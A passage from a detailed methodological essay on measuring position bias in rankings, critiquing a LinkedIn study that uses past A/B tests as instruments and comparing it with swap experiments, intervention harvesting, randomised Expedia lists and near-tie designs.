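The campaign's mean click rate would be a better one. The paper does not state it, but the residual standard error of 0.089 is enough to work it out approximately. If a share m of views ends in a click, the variance of the outcome is m(1 − m). Position and predicted click rate explain very little of whether any one view ends in a click, so nearly all of this variance remains in the residual:

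m(1 − m) ≈ 0.089² ≈ 0.0079

This gives a mean click rate of about 0.8%, so the gain per place is about 9% (0.07 / 0.8). The 9% is calculated from the published results, and Friedberg and colleagues do not report it themselves.

The uncertainty matters more than the choice between 9% and 12%. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.13 points per place, or roughly 1% to 16% of the mean click rate. Only about 3,200 of Campaign A's 402,358 views (0.8%) ended in a click. The interval may also be too narrow. The analysis uses at most one view of a campaign per request, but someone who opened the feed several times that day could contribute several views. The paper describes adjusting for such repetition only in its study of connection recommendations.

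The model is linear, so the percentage gain also depends on the starting position. Without the control for predicted click rate, the fitted click rate is 1.6% minus 0.12 percentage points for each position. It falls below zero after about position 13, but the data extend to position 30. Click rates cannot be negative, so the true effect of position must get smaller further down the feed. Friedberg and colleagues contrast their 12% with the 50.81% that a study of near-ties found for the top two positions, and the shrinking effect may explain part of that difference.

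### A change in who saw the advertisement

Adding predicted click rate as a control shrank the 2SLS estimate from −0.0012 to −0.0007. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that this is because views in higher positions also had higher predicted click rates. That would be enough to change an OLS estimate, but 2SLS without controls uses only the difference between the two arms, so the control can change the estimate only if the average predicted click rate also differed between them.

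The published coefficients show how large this difference was. In the preferred regression, the coefficient on predicted click rate is 0.70. Let d be the change in average predicted click rate that accompanied each place the test moved the advertisement down. The two 2SLS estimates are then related by:

−0.0012 = −0.0007 + 0.70 × d

Solving for d gives about −0.0007. For each position the test moved campaign A up, the average predicted click rate of the people who saw it rose by about 0.07 percentage points.

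The standard errors also give a rough idea of how far the test moved the campaign. If the arms were of equal size and the usual formula applies, the difference in mean position was:

2 × 0.089 / (√402,358 × 0.0003) ≈ 0.9 places

So the arms differed by about one place in position and about 0.07 points in average predicted click rate. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in predicted click rate. The standard error on predicted click rate in the OLS regression implies that predictions for campaign A had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that spread, the averages of two random halves of the data would seldom differ by more than 0.004 points, or somewhat more if many people saw the advertisement repeatedly.

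These calculations, which again go beyond what the paper reports, suggest that the bidding test changed the audience as well as the position. Friedberg and colleagues were right that the test did not alter the prediction model, but it did change which users' predictions entered the data, probably because the automatic procedure won more auctions for people who were likely to click. An instrument from the other side of the market should avoid this problem.

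Controlling for predicted click rate removes the part of the leak that LinkedIn's model could predict. Any part the model missed is still in the preferred estimate, and a shift of only one place does little to dilute it. If the audience in the higher-placed arm was 0.03 points more likely to click for reasons the model missed, the true effect would be 0.04 points per place instead of 0.07, which would match the OLS estimate.

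### Why the OLS estimate was the smallest

Confounding by relevance should normally make the OLS estimate the largest of the three, because OLS credits position with some of the effect of users' interest. Peysakhovich and Eckles give the general formula for a regression with one cause and one unobserved confounder. With W for position and U for the user's unobserved interest, it is:

expected OLS estimate = β + γ × Cov(W, U) / Var(W)

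Here β is the true effect of moving down one place, and γ is the effect of interest on clicks, which is positive. If users who are more interested see the advertisement higher up, the covariance is negative, and the added term makes the estimate more negative than β. LinkedIn's OLS regression controls for predicted click rate, so U is only the interest that the prediction does not capture, but the same argument applies.

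The order was reversed for campaign A. If the true effect is −0.0007, the added term must be +0.0003, so among views with the same predicted click rate, those lower in the feed went to users who were *more* interested. Peysakhovich and Eckles point out that confounding can bias a plain regression in either direction, and it could have produced this bias in at least two ways.

People who scroll far are probably keener than average. If the prediction model does not fully account for this, users who reach the lower positions will be keener than their predicted click rates suggest, and the click rate will fall less steeply down the feed than it otherwise would.

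Bidding could have the same effect. Once predicted click rate is held constant, much of the remaining variation in position comes from what the advertiser and its competitors bid. For instance, if many advertisers bid to reach senior managers, and senior managers were more interested in campaign A than LinkedIn predicted, the advertisement would appear lower in the feeds of some of its best prospects. *Advertising Response Measurement*, a set of lecture notes, points out that search advertisers with high click rates may invest either more or less in their bids, so selection can work in either direction.

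The estimates could also differ without any confounding. OLS uses every position in which the advertisement appeared, while 2SLS uses only the changes in position that the test caused. If the test mostly moved campaign A between positions near the top of the feed, where each position probably matters more, 2SLS would give a larger effect per position, and both estimates could be accurate averages.

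But chance alone could explain the reversal, because the preferred estimate differs from the OLS estimate by 0.0003, about one standard error. The 2SLS estimate without the control differs from OLS by more than chance would readily explain, but it includes the change in audience. For this campaign, the results therefore do not establish that OLS was wrong, or in which direction. They are stronger evidence that position has some effect than that the instrument corrected a known bias.

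### The choice of five campaigns

Friedberg and colleagues plot their estimates for five campaigns, including campaign A. They started with the 50 campaigns that appeared most often and picked those with the most statistically significant first stages. This is sensible because a campaign that the test barely moved would produce an estimate too imprecise to be useful. Selecting on the position effect itself would have been much more damaging.

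It still makes the results hard to generalise. The campaigns that moved most are probably those where the automatic procedure chose very different bids from the old one. Their advertisers may have been bidding badly before the test, or may have been seeking an unusual audience. A strong first stage also doesn't guarantee a small bias, because the procedure may have changed the audience most in the same campaigns whose positions it changed most. The leak would then grow along with the first stage.

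Friedberg and colleagues define a system's position effect as the average of the effects for individual items, which they would estimate from a random sample. Five campaigns selected for their response to a bidding test are not a random sample. Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge that the position effect probably varies among both campaigns and users.

The search-engine results suggest that this variation could be large. If the effect can differ by up to 100% between types of advertisement, an average from five heavily promoted campaigns could be far from the true effect for a small or little-known advertiser. Friedberg and colleagues propose randomising the positions of some of the campaigns that the bidding test did not move. This would bring back some of the drawbacks of shuffling, but only for campaigns about which the past test provides no information.

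## Evidence from LinkedIn's connection recommendations

Campaign A had too few clicks for a precise estimate. Friedberg and colleagues had far more data in their other application, People You May Know, and the standard errors there are tiny. The estimated position effects are also so large that they cannot hold for most of the list.

### Viewers, candidates and four predictions

The member who opens the page is the viewer, and the people the page recommends are candidates. *Position-Bias Correction for Predictive and Ranking Systems* (2024), a patent application that repeats the study's results, describes each suggestion as having the candidate's photograph, name, job title and number of connections shared with the viewer. Each suggestion also has separate buttons to send an invitation and to dismiss the suggestion.

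The ranking score combines predictions of how likely the user is to invite the candidate, how likely the candidate is to accept, how much the two will interact once connected, and how active the candidate will then be on LinkedIn generally. LinkedIn trains the invitation model on past invitations from the same page, so any effect of position on those invitations carries over into its predictions.

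Friedberg and colleagues used tests of the acceptance model and of the score's weights as instruments because these tests did not change the invitation model. The justification in the patent application is that whether someone accepts an invitation is unrelated to whether they were relevant to the person who sent it. This is hard to believe when the page displays shared connections, since two people with 40 colleagues in common have probably met.

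### The estimates

The data contain 38,553,973 viewer-candidate pairs, with 3,823,649 viewers and 24,596,318 candidates. Each recommendation has one of 22 reasons, such as a shared university, employer or region. LinkedIn randomly assigned viewers to one of two versions of the ranking. The regressions use a tenth of the pairs (3,855,397 rows), and the outcome is 1 if the viewer sent an invitation and 0 otherwise.

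| Method | Adjusts for | Coefficient on position | Standard error | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2SLS | Nothing | −0.038 | 0.001 | 0.192 |
| 2SLS | Predicted invitation | −0.038 | 0.0005 | 0.199 |
| 2SLS | Predicted invitation, session depth | −0.063 | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| OLS | Predicted invitation, session depth | −0.005 | 0.0001 | −0.196 |

Friedberg and colleagues prefer the estimate of −0.063, which accounts for session depth (the number of recommendations the viewer received in the session). They worried that a difference in depth between the arms might reflect better or worse matches. But accounting for depth does not control for match quality. The model still requires the test to affect invitations only through position and depth, so better matches would still bias the result.

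The paper describes the results as a 3.8% to 6.3% higher probability of an invitation for each place a candidate moves up. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, these are percentage points, not relative increases. The residual standard error and R² of the simplest regression imply that the outcome has a variance of 0.231² / 1.520, or about 0.035. For a yes-or-no outcome, that corresponds to an average invitation rate of about 3.6%. Moving up one place would therefore roughly double the average candidate's chance of an invitation, or nearly triple it on the preferred estimate.

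### A line that falls below zero

The simplest fitted line starts at 0.192 and falls by 0.038 per position, so it reaches zero after about five positions (0.192 / 0.038 ≈ 5.1). It also has to pass through the average invitation rate of 3.6%, which puts the average candidate in about position 4. Moving that candidate down one place would lower the predicted rate by 3.8 points to −0.2%, which is impossible. A drop of 6.3 points would be impossible for the same reason.

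A straight line can fail in this way and still be an accurate average of the steps the test affected. For example, viewers might invite 8% of the candidates in position 1 but only 4% of the same people in position 2. If the test mostly moved candidates between those two positions, an estimate near 3.8 points would be correct. But the steps further down would have to be much smaller. The study's 7.1 million sessions averaged about 5.4 recommendations and 0.2 invitations each, which is too few invitations for every step to add 3.8 points. LinkedIn also displays the candidates in a grid, where moving along a row may matter less than moving down to the next row.

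Friedberg and colleagues do not report how far the test moved candidates in each category, so nobody outside LinkedIn can tell which steps the estimate describes. At best, it applies to a step or two near the top.

### Instruments that are only partly random

A more basic problem is that each of the study's two dozen instruments multiplies the viewer's assignment by a reason for the recommendation, and LinkedIn randomised only the assignment. Viewers may be more inclined to invite people from their old university than strangers in the same city, wherever those people appear in the recommendations.

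Suppose that position has no effect on invitations and that the test changes nothing. In both arms, half the candidates are former classmates, with an average position of 2 and an invitation rate of 6%. The other half are people from the same region, with an average position of 6 and an invitation rate of 2%. In the new arm, one instrument equals 1 only for classmates, and another equals 1 only for regional candidates. Both equal 0 for everyone in the old arm, so the first stage predicts the overall average position, 4, for all of them.

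| Group | Predicted position | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates, new arm | 2 | 6% |
| Everyone, old arm | 4 | 4% |
| Regional candidates, new arm | 6 | 2% |

The second stage fits a perfect line and estimates a loss of one percentage point per position, but this entire estimated loss comes from viewers' preference for classmates. A strong first stage would not reveal the problem, because the categories do differ in average position.

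Including the categories as controls would prevent this, since the regression would then compare classmates in one arm with only the classmates in the other. *Two-stage least squares with treatment-covariate interactions for treatment effect heterogeneity* (2025) analyses the usual form of the method, which includes the covariates for this reason. The LinkedIn tables list no category controls. The residual degrees of freedom, which fall by one for each variable in a regression, also allow for only the variables listed.

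Borusyak and Hull (2023), in *Nonrandom Exposure to Exogenous Shocks*, study a more general form of this problem, in which an instrument combines a random shock with characteristics that are not random. They subtract the instrument's expected value, which they call recentring. For LinkedIn, this would mean subtracting the share of viewers in the new arm from the assignment, then multiplying the result by the category. Sheng and Torgovitsky (2026), in *What's the Magic Formula Instrument?*, show that recentring can be fragile when researchers have to guess how likely each shock was. In a study of Chinese railways, slightly different guesses produced estimates ranging from large negative to large positive effects. LinkedIn would not have to guess, because it set the probabilities itself.

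Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons were not random, but they conclude only that their estimate assumes the same position effect in every category. In the example above, the position effect is zero in every category, so this assumption holds, but the estimate is still wrong.

### The control for predicted invitations

Controlling for the predicted probability of an invitation should remove part of this bias, because that probability should be higher for classmates than for strangers. Adding this control left the coefficient on position at −0.038, which looks reassuring, but the corresponding control in the advertising study cut the estimate by more than a third.

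The constant is less reassuring. It rose from 0.192 to 0.199 when the control was added, yet both fitted lines must give the same average invitation rate at the same average position. The control must therefore contribute about −0.007 on average. Rounding in the published figures could bring this closer to −0.002, but not above zero. Because the control is a predicted probability, which cannot be negative, its coefficient must be negative.

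At any given position, then, the regression predicts *fewer* invitations for the candidates that LinkedIn's model rated as more likely to be invited. For campaign A, the corresponding coefficient was +0.70. One explanation is that the position coefficient already captured much of the difference in relevance. Strong candidates tend to rank high, so an inflated position effect predicts too many invitations for them, and the control offsets the excess. The paper does not publish this coefficient, and Friedberg and colleagues do not make this calculation.

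### Different people in the same category

Even if the analysis controlled for category, the test might have changed who appeared within each category. For instance, a new acceptance model might replace distant former classmates with closer ones, whom viewers might invite more often in any position.

The advertising analysis followed the same campaign in both arms, whereas Friedberg and colleagues compare groups of mostly different people. They ask whether a candidate would get more invitations in position 2 than in position 3, but the average candidate appears only 1.6 times in the full data, so many of those in the regressions must appear there only once.

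Other LinkedIn tests show how much a change in the algorithm can alter these groups. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes one that changed how the company selected candidates before ranking them. The existing method counted the connections a candidate shared with the viewer, which favoured people with large networks. The new one used shared connections as a fraction of the candidate's network. Friedberg and colleagues did not use this test, which directly targeted the choice of candidates. A new acceptance model would probably change the mix of candidates less, but the study does not include the comparison of candidates in the two arms needed to confirm this.

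### Results for whole sessions

In an appendix, Friedberg and colleagues repeat the analysis by session. They use the number of candidates in the top four positions and the number lower down to explain the total number of invitations the viewer sent.

| Method | Each candidate in positions 1 to 4 | Each candidate lower down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2SLS | +0.015 | −0.130 | 0.145 |
| OLS | −0.009 | +0.208 | −0.217 |

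The paper interprets the 2SLS difference as a gain of 14.5 percentage points for a candidate who moves from a lower position into the top four. The OLS result has the opposite sign, and the paper rejects it because it fails a sanity check.

The 2SLS result also fails a plausibility check. It implies that each extra candidate below position 4 reduces the session's total by 0.13 invitations, when the average session produces only about 0.2. Extra suggestions might distract a viewer a little, but hardly that much. For a session with four candidates at the top and four below, the fitted line gives −0.07 invitations. About 90% of the supposed gain of 14.5 points comes from the −0.13 coefficient.

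The gain is also too large to fit the data. The published regressions imply that an average session had about 3.5 candidates in the top four positions and 1.9 lower down. Even if viewers had sent all their invitations to candidates in the top four, those candidates' invitation rate would have been only 5.6%, so moving them down could not have lowered it by 14.5 percentage points on average.

The two counts do not measure any one person's position. In a single list of five or more people, the top four positions hold four candidates whatever the order. Moving a person from position 7 to position 3 pushes another out of the top four, so both counts stay the same. Unless positions restart in each section of the page, the regression can use only differences in how many candidates viewers saw, much as a pooled first stage can reflect session length alone.

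Session length can be both a cause and a result of sending invitations. People looking to expand their network probably scroll further and send more invitations, which would explain the positive OLS coefficient on lower positions. The negative 2SLS coefficient could arise if one ranker put better matches at the top and viewers left after inviting them. It could also come from differences between categories, since the session regressions have no category controls either.

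Friedberg and colleagues find it reassuring that 0.145 is of the same order of magnitude as their estimates for a single place. The agreement is weak support, because both analyses use the same test and build their instruments the same way.

### Spillovers between members

Every viewer can also be someone else's candidate, so an invitation from a member in one arm of the test can pre-empt one from a member in the other. Friedberg and colleagues calculate their standard errors without accounting for correlation among the invitations a candidate receives. They describe these spillovers as very complex to model and say that tests of People You May Know usually do not address them.

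Nandy and colleagues measured effects on the people LinkedIn recommended. They assigned these candidates, rather than viewers, to one ranker or another, and merged the two rankings so that each candidate appeared close to where their assigned ranker would have put them. A new method of selecting candidates increased the number of recommended members who visited in a given week by 0.51% and their total visits by 0.57%. A new ranking model that favoured people likely to return after an invitation raised the same measures by 0.13% and 0.11%. Only 40% of viewers were in the experiment, so the full effects would be larger.

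Some returning members would have opened People You May Know themselves, in either arm of any viewer-side test then running, which would blur the comparison between the arms. But effects of this size seem far too small to explain why the 2SLS coefficient was at least seven times the OLS coefficient.

LinkedIn has since improved how it limits spillovers in other products. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) group members who interact and assign each group to one arm. They measure spillover as the share of a creator's or job poster's interactions that involve people in the opposite arm. Their algorithm reduced this share from about 30% to under 10%, but they still needed a statistical correction for the remainder. Grouping can improve future tests, but it cannot remove spillovers from an old test that assigned viewers one at a time.

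### Whether position raised invitations at all

If −0.038 were right, OLS would have missed almost nine-tenths of the position effect. Confounding by relevance normally makes OLS overstate the effect. For OLS to understate it this much, viewers would have to be far more interested in the lower-ranked candidates than LinkedIn predicted. Some of this is possible, because the ranking also serves goals other than the viewer's and favours candidates who are likely to become more active. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the −0.038 estimate compares categories that differ in both rank and appeal.

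That explanation weakens the evidence for both the sign and the size of the effect. Categories that viewers like tend to rank higher, so the flaw in the instruments would probably produce a negative coefficient even if position had no effect. Viewers very likely notice the first few faces more than later ones, but these regressions provide little independent evidence of it, and their estimates of the effect's size are not usable.

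LinkedIn could check this with its existing records by reporting the first stage for each category and either adding category controls or recentring the instruments. The 2024 patent application includes no such check and no new estimates, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The application still proposes using position effects estimated this way to adjust the invitation model's training data. If those estimates are inflated, the adjustment would favour candidates simply because they had ranked low.

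## Evidence from swaps, paired rankers and near-ties

The LinkedIn estimates are hard to interpret because the tests behind them changed more than position. A company can avoid much of this problem by randomly swapping items, or by comparing where two past rankers would have put the same item for the same request. Researchers have also used near-ties, in which two items' scores are so close that their order is almost arbitrary.

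### Swapping two items at random

A swap experiment exchanges the items in two positions of a ranker's list, such as 1 and k, in a random half of requests. The two positions then hold items of the same average relevance, so any difference in their click rates comes from position. Under the position-based model, dividing the click rate in position k by the click rate in position 1 gives p_k/p₁, the relative examination probability.

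*Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a version of this experiment at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for services such as plumbing and house cleaning. Half of the traffic got ordinary results. For the other half, the software chose one of 11 pairs of positions and swapped the professionals in them if the list was long enough. Ten of the pairs were adjacent, from positions 1 and 2 through 10 and 11, and the other was positions 11 and 19. The main outcome was whether the visitor contacted a professional.

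Each pair was due for a swap in only about 4.5% of searches, so most of the professionals in position 1 were still the ranker's first choices. To correct for this, Demsyn-Jones calculated separate contact rates for the professionals the ranker had put in a position and those swapped into it, then weighted the two rates equally.

Suppose the ranker's first choice has relevance 0.20 and its second choice 0.10, and visitors examine position 2 half as often as position 1. In position 1, the two professionals get contact rates of 0.20 and 0.10, an average of 0.15. In position 2, they get 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.075. The ratio of the averages is 0.5, which is correct. Using only the unswapped lists would give 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 and greatly overstate the effect of position.

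Thumbtack had made this error, and its earlier estimates from non-randomised data showed a much steeper decline than the swaps did. The swaps still showed a large effect in the first few positions, but little change between positions 11 and 19. Position 10, the last on the first page, did slightly better than position 9.

Demsyn-Jones compared position 10 with position 1 by multiplying the nine ratios between neighbouring positions. This makes good use of small swaps, but errors can accumulate. If every ratio were 2% too high, the product would be about 20% too high.

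The programme reduced the share of visitors who contacted anyone by 0.47%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Airbnb's full shuffle had reduced bookings by up to 8%. Contacts and bookings are different outcomes, but the gap suggests why a company might accept occasional swaps and refuse a full shuffle.

Thumbtack also recorded how far visitors scrolled. Even among those who had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts fell more sharply down the list than the company's own measure of quality did. Visitors may have scrolled past some professionals without considering them, or trusted the ranking and preferred whoever was near the top. A swap can't separate these explanations, because the p_k it estimates includes every effect of position on behaviour. The position-based model attributes the whole effect to examination.

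### Clicks and purchases in randomised hotel lists

Expedia, the travel-booking company, put hotels in random order for about a third of the searches in a public dataset from 2012 and 2013. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used these searches to measure separately how position affects clicks and purchases. The estimates below come from regressions that control for hotel characteristics and destination.

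| Outcome | Change per place down, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the hotel | −0.186 | 0.002 |
| Purchase | −0.012 | below 0.001 |
| Purchase, among hotels clicked | −0.001 | 0.010 |

A hotel in a higher position got more clicks and more purchases, but people who clicked on it were no more likely to buy. In the randomised searches, 3,930 purchases followed 58,501 clicks, a rate of about 6.7%. Multiplying the click effect of 0.186 points by this rate gives 0.0125 points, almost exactly the measured effect on purchases. Position therefore seems to have affected sales only by changing which hotels people opened.

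Under Expedia's ordinary ranking, by contrast, people who clicked on a hotel were also more likely to book it if it ranked higher. Ursu attributes this to the ranker putting more suitable hotels at the top. The same confounding distorts a plain comparison of clicks.

The effect of position on clicks was far from linear. Hotels in the top five positions had a click rate 6.2 points higher than those in position 21 or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points in positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points in positions 16 to 20.

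Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and included a disproportionate number that ended in a purchase. Leaving out searches without a click removes the same number of unclicked results from each position, at least among lists of equal length. The ratios between positions should therefore stay the same, but the effects in percentage points are larger than they would be across all Expedia users.

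Ursu also used a model of how people search to estimate the position effect in dollars. The average was $2.64 per position in the dissertation and $1.92 in the 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. Both are low for this literature, where an earlier estimate made without randomised data was $35.

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same randomised lists to estimate which hotels gain most from a higher position. Moving up one place added an average of 0.14 points to a hotel's click rate, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 points. Cheaper hotels gained more. With other characteristics held at their average, the gain was 0.19 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price and below 0.07 for one at the 90th. Hotels with more appealing characteristics also gained more, from a median of 0.05 points in the bottom percentile of appeal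 to over 0.2 in the top percentile.

Greminger's average is lower than Ursu's 0.186, probably in part because Greminger compared hotels only within the same search. Every search in the data has a click, so hotels in short lists have high click rates, and short lists contain only the first few positions. Comparing hotels across searches can therefore make the decline look steeper.

The variation between hotels is by itself consistent with the position-based model, in which more relevant items gain more points from the same move. Only a difference in *percentage* gains would count against it. Greminger focuses on points because they determine how many more rooms a platform will sell.

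*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) gives more direct evidence against the model. It fits randomly sorted Expedia searches with a model in which the chance of a click also depends on earlier clicks. The coefficients imply that one earlier click cuts the odds of clicking on a given later hotel by about 95%. If so, examination depends on what appears higher up as well as on position.

That figure is probably exaggerated if the paper used the same public data. In a dataset where every search has at least one click, a user who didn't click on any of the first ten hotels must have clicked on one further down. This creates a negative relationship between clicks even if users consider each hotel independently. Some of the relationship may well be real, since people who find a suitable hotel have less reason to continue, but it is hard to tell how much from these data.

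### Harvesting swaps from past rankers

Swaps make some lists slightly worse. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with a method they call *intervention harvesting*, in which they look for cases where past rankers would have put the same item in different positions.

The analyst chooses two positions, k and k′, and works out where each past ranker would have put every candidate for each request. An item enters the *interventional set* for these positions if one ranker would have put it at k and another at k′. The user saw only one of these lists, and no request needs to occur twice. The analyst needs to know what the other ranker would have done, so a log of displayed items and clicks is enough only if the company stored its old rankers' output or can rerun them.

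The next step is to correct for how often each ranker was in use. Suppose ranker A handled 900 requests and ranker B handled 100. A always put item X in position 1 and item Y in position 3, and B did the reverse. X has relevance 0.20 and Y has relevance 0.10. Users always examine position 1 and examine position 3 half the time.

| Item | Position | Ranker | Displays | Clicks | Clicks divided by weight |
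|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | A | 900 | 180 | 0.20 |
| Y | 1 | B | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| X | 3 | B | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Y | 3 | A | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |

Position 1 received 190 clicks and position 3 received 55, a ratio of 0.29. This is too low because position 1 mostly held the more relevant item. Agarwal and colleagues divide each click by the number of requests handled by the rankers that would have put that item in that position. These weighted clicks add up to 0.30 for position 1 and 0.15 for position 3, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5.

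The reason this works in general is that the same request-item pairs contribute to both totals. Let r be the total relevance of the pairs in the interventional set, averaged over requests. Then:

expected weighted clicks at k = p_k × r

expected weighted clicks at k′ = p_k′ × r

Dividing the first line by the second gives p_k/p_k′. The analyst never observes r, but it is the same in both lines and cancels.

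### What harvesting assumes

Friedberg and colleagues group this method with others that assume there are no uncontrolled confounders. They object that most past changes to LinkedIn's rankers improved the relevance predictions, so different rankers put qualitatively different results in the same position.

Harvesting can avoid this problem because it compares the same items for the same requests, rather than everything in position 1 with everything in position 3. If the company assigned rankers at random, the choice of ranker is unrelated to how relevant those items are, so the comparison controls for relevance whether or not anyone has measured it. A test of a new relevance model can therefore be suitable for harvesting, even though it would usually violate the exclusion restriction in an instrumental-variable analysis. Restricting the comparison to items that both rankers would have displayed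 also removes the change in audience that probably affected LinkedIn's advertising estimate.

Harvesting requires every ranker to receive the same mix of requests. Random assignment ensures this in an A/B test. A company can also use rankers that it ran one after another, but only if the mix of requests did not change. If a shop replaced its ranker in early December, for example, an analyst might mistake the behaviour of Christmas shoppers for an effect of position.

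The method also depends on the position-based model. A more accurate ranker changes an item's neighbours as well as its position. If users stop once they find something suitable, fewer of them will reach position 3 in the more accurate ranker's list, and the method would wrongly attribute the lower click rate to position 3 itself. LinkedIn's objection partly applies here, although the problem comes from neighbouring items rather than unmeasured relevance.

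### Two trials checked against swaps

Agarwal and colleagues tested harvesting on the full-text search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, between May and August 2018. They collected about 53,000 queries and 25,600 clicks. Half of the queries went to an experiment that swapped the first result with one further down, and the other half went to one of three rankers chosen at random.

The rankers were about equally accurate but often ordered documents differently. All three put a document in the same position only 7.39% of the time, so about 93% of documents could contribute to the estimate. The harvested curve lay mostly within the 95% confidence interval from the swaps, and its own interval was considerably narrower.

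The second trial used Google Drive search, which showed up to five results as people typed. It covered 877,689 queries over two weeks in April 2018, with users randomly assigned to the existing ranker or a new one. These rankers were much more alike than those in the first trial. They produced the same top five for 75.26% of queries and put 74.5% of results in the same position in the remaining queries, so only about 6% of all results differed in position.

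Most of those moves were near the bottom. The interventional set for positions 4 and 5 contained 92,343 cases, but the one for positions 1 and 5 contained only 244. To avoid relying on so few long moves, Agarwal and colleagues estimated all the positions together, fitting one examination probability for each position and one average relevance for each pair of positions. In simulations, multiplying the ratios between neighbouring positions needed at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

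The harvested curve for Google Drive closely resembled the one from swaps of neighbouring results. A method that modelled relevance statistically gave estimates far from both, and raw click rates were even further off. The swap data came from a different period and a different ranker, so the match is an imperfect check.

These trials are better evidence than anything in the LinkedIn study, which did not compare its estimates with deliberate randomisation. The arXiv trial also partly tests the position-based model. Swaps leave the rest of the list in place, while changing the ranker rearranges it, so a strong influence from neighbouring results could have made the two curves differ. But the arXiv trial had few queries and wide intervals for the swaps. Both trials also concerned search, where people usually arrive with a purpose, and people browsing a social media feed may behave differently.

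### Near-ties in advertising auctions

A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If one advertisement has a ranking score of 10.01 and its rival has 9.99, the first gets the higher position although the two scores are almost the same. A tiny change would have reversed them. *Performative Power* writes out the regression that Narayanan and Kalyanam used for search advertisements in the top two positions:

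y = α + ξ·I[p = 1] + γ₁z + γ₂z·I[p = 1] + g(keyword)

Here y is the click rate, z is the ranking score, and I[p = 1] is 1 for an advertisement in the top position and 0 otherwise. The γ terms let the click rate rise or fall with the score at a different rate on each side of the cut-off. The estimated position effect is ξ, the jump in click rate at the cut-off.

Advertisers do not normally know their rivals' scores. Narayanan and Kalyanam had data from four retailers that had competed for advertising space on Google. The largest had bought the other three, but they kept advertising separately for a time.

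*Sridhar Narayanan* (Zimmerman, 2015), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that the advertisement directly under the search box and the top one on the right of the page each got about 20% more clicks than the one below it. Moving from third to second place had no effect. Among the advertisements on the right, moving from fourth to third increased clicks by 10.7%, from sixth to fifth by 16.7%, and from seventh to sixth by 19.5%, but moving from eighth to seventh had no effect.

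The page layout partly explains this. The third advertisement on the right was beside the first unpaid result, where people were already looking, and the fifth was just below the point where users had to start scrolling. Unlike a linear model such as LinkedIn's, the position-based model can fit such an uneven curve because it allows any examination probability at each position.

Narayanan said the estimates were sometimes only a third or a quarter of those from a plain comparison. Thumbtack and Expedia also found that non-randomised data exaggerated the effect, so the opposite result for LinkedIn's campaign A looks unusual. According to *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, the effect was stronger for smaller advertisers, and weaker at weekends and when the keyword named a brand or product.

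The design works only if advertisements on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike. *Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection* (2019) found a case on Bing where they were not. Over three weeks in October 2015, advertisements with a score above 15.17 appeared in the second position. The standard method gave an estimated 1.91% increase in clicks from this position, but average bids were higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

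Scores in these auctions usually multiply the bid by the predicted click rate. If Bing's score does too, the lower bids just above the cut-off imply that those advertisements would have attracted more clicks anyway, so the estimate would be too high. Ordinary recommendations involve no bids, so no one can choose a side of the cut-off by adjusting a bid.

### Why one estimate is 51% and another 12%

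Friedberg and colleagues compare their 12% for campaign A with the near-tie estimate of 50.81% from an unpublished 2022 manuscript by Hermle and Martini, but the two figures measure quite different things.

| | Hermle and Martini | LinkedIn's campaign A |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 50.81% | 12% |
| Movement | From second position to first | One place, averaged over the moves the test caused |
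| Advertisements | Neighbouring pairs with almost equal predicted relevance | One large campaign that the bidding test moved strongly |
| Method | Jump in click rate at a tie | Straight line through all feed positions, using the test as an instrument |

Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the near-tie estimate is larger because position has more influence when two advertisements are equally relevant. This could be true if users choose between them. The order might decide which of two equally good advertisements gets the click, whereas a much better one might get it from either position. But the position-based model does not allow for this, and predicts the same percentage gain whether or not the scores are close.

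The difference in positions could account for the gap without any such effect. Suppose users examine position 1 every time and position 2 with probability 0.66, with the probability falling steadily to 0.40 at position 10. Moving from position 2 to position 1 then raises the click rate by 52%. Across positions 10 to 1, moving up one position adds only 0.067 to the examination probability on average. If the average examination probability is 0.53, that is an increase of about 12%.

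The baselines may differ too, since LinkedIn's 12% is not relative to the campaign's average click rate. The LinkedIn paper also gives no standard error for the 50.81%. Neither number should serve as a general estimate of how much position matters for advertisements.

Friedberg and colleagues also argue that near-ties tend to involve items of low relevance, or items the model is poor at telling apart, so results from near-ties do not generalize to other items. The concern is reasonable, but two excellent items can also have similar scores. A company could check for this problem by comparing the relevance of its near-ties with that of other pairs in the same positions.

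### How the designs compare

| Design | Why items move | Main assumption | Cases it says little about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Random order | Users treat the list like an ordinary one | Users' behaviour with a well-ordered list |
| Pair swaps | Random exchange of two items | Ratios from different pairs combine into one curve | Moves between positions never swapped |
| Harvesting | Random choice of ranker | The position-based model holds, and each ranker's placements are known | Items that every ranker put in the same place |
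| Near-ties | Tiny differences in score | Items on either side of the cut-off are alike | Items that clearly beat their neighbours |
| Past test as instrument | Random assignment to a test | The test affects clicks only through position | Items the test did not move |

A company that can reconstruct its old rankings would usually do better to start with harvesting than with LinkedIn's method. Harvesting can use many more tests, and it compares identical request-item pairs, which removes problems that LinkedIn tried to handle with controls. The company can then check the result with a small swap experiment, as in the arXiv trial. A company that has only the assignments and clicks, and not the old rankers, may have to use an instrument.

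### Items and users outside the test

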